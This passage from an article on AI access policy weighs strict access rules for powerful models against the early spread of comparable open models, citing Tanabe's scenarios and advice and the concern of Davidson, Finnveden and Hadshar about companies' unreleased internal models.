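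Strict access rules have the greatest effect when comparable models take a long time to become widely available. The rules then keep a dangerous capability from attackers for longer, but they also give those with access longer to use it against everyone else. Appeals, audits and access for courts and legislatures matter most in this case. If comparable models spread early, strict rules mainly burden defenders who lack approved access.

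Tanabe judged in June 2026 that the world was in the first scenario. In August, SemiAnalysis thought the open model Kimi K3 might outscore Fable 5, which suggests some movement towards the second. Which scenario applies can also differ by field, so a cybersecurity capability might spread while developers still controlled a biological one.

Tanabe thinks a shift to broad availability would leave little time to prepare for misuse. She advises companies to assume that attacks will do damage and to set up rapid response systems. She also advises governments to secure access through diplomacy and consider developing their own AI.

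Neither open models nor fair rules for applicants directly control the lead that most worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which comes from models a company uses internally but has not released. An open model that matches last spring's best product does not match an unreleased one, and fair rules don't help if the company accepts no applications. Only a limit on internal use, or access for independent institutions from the day that use begins, would cover such a model.
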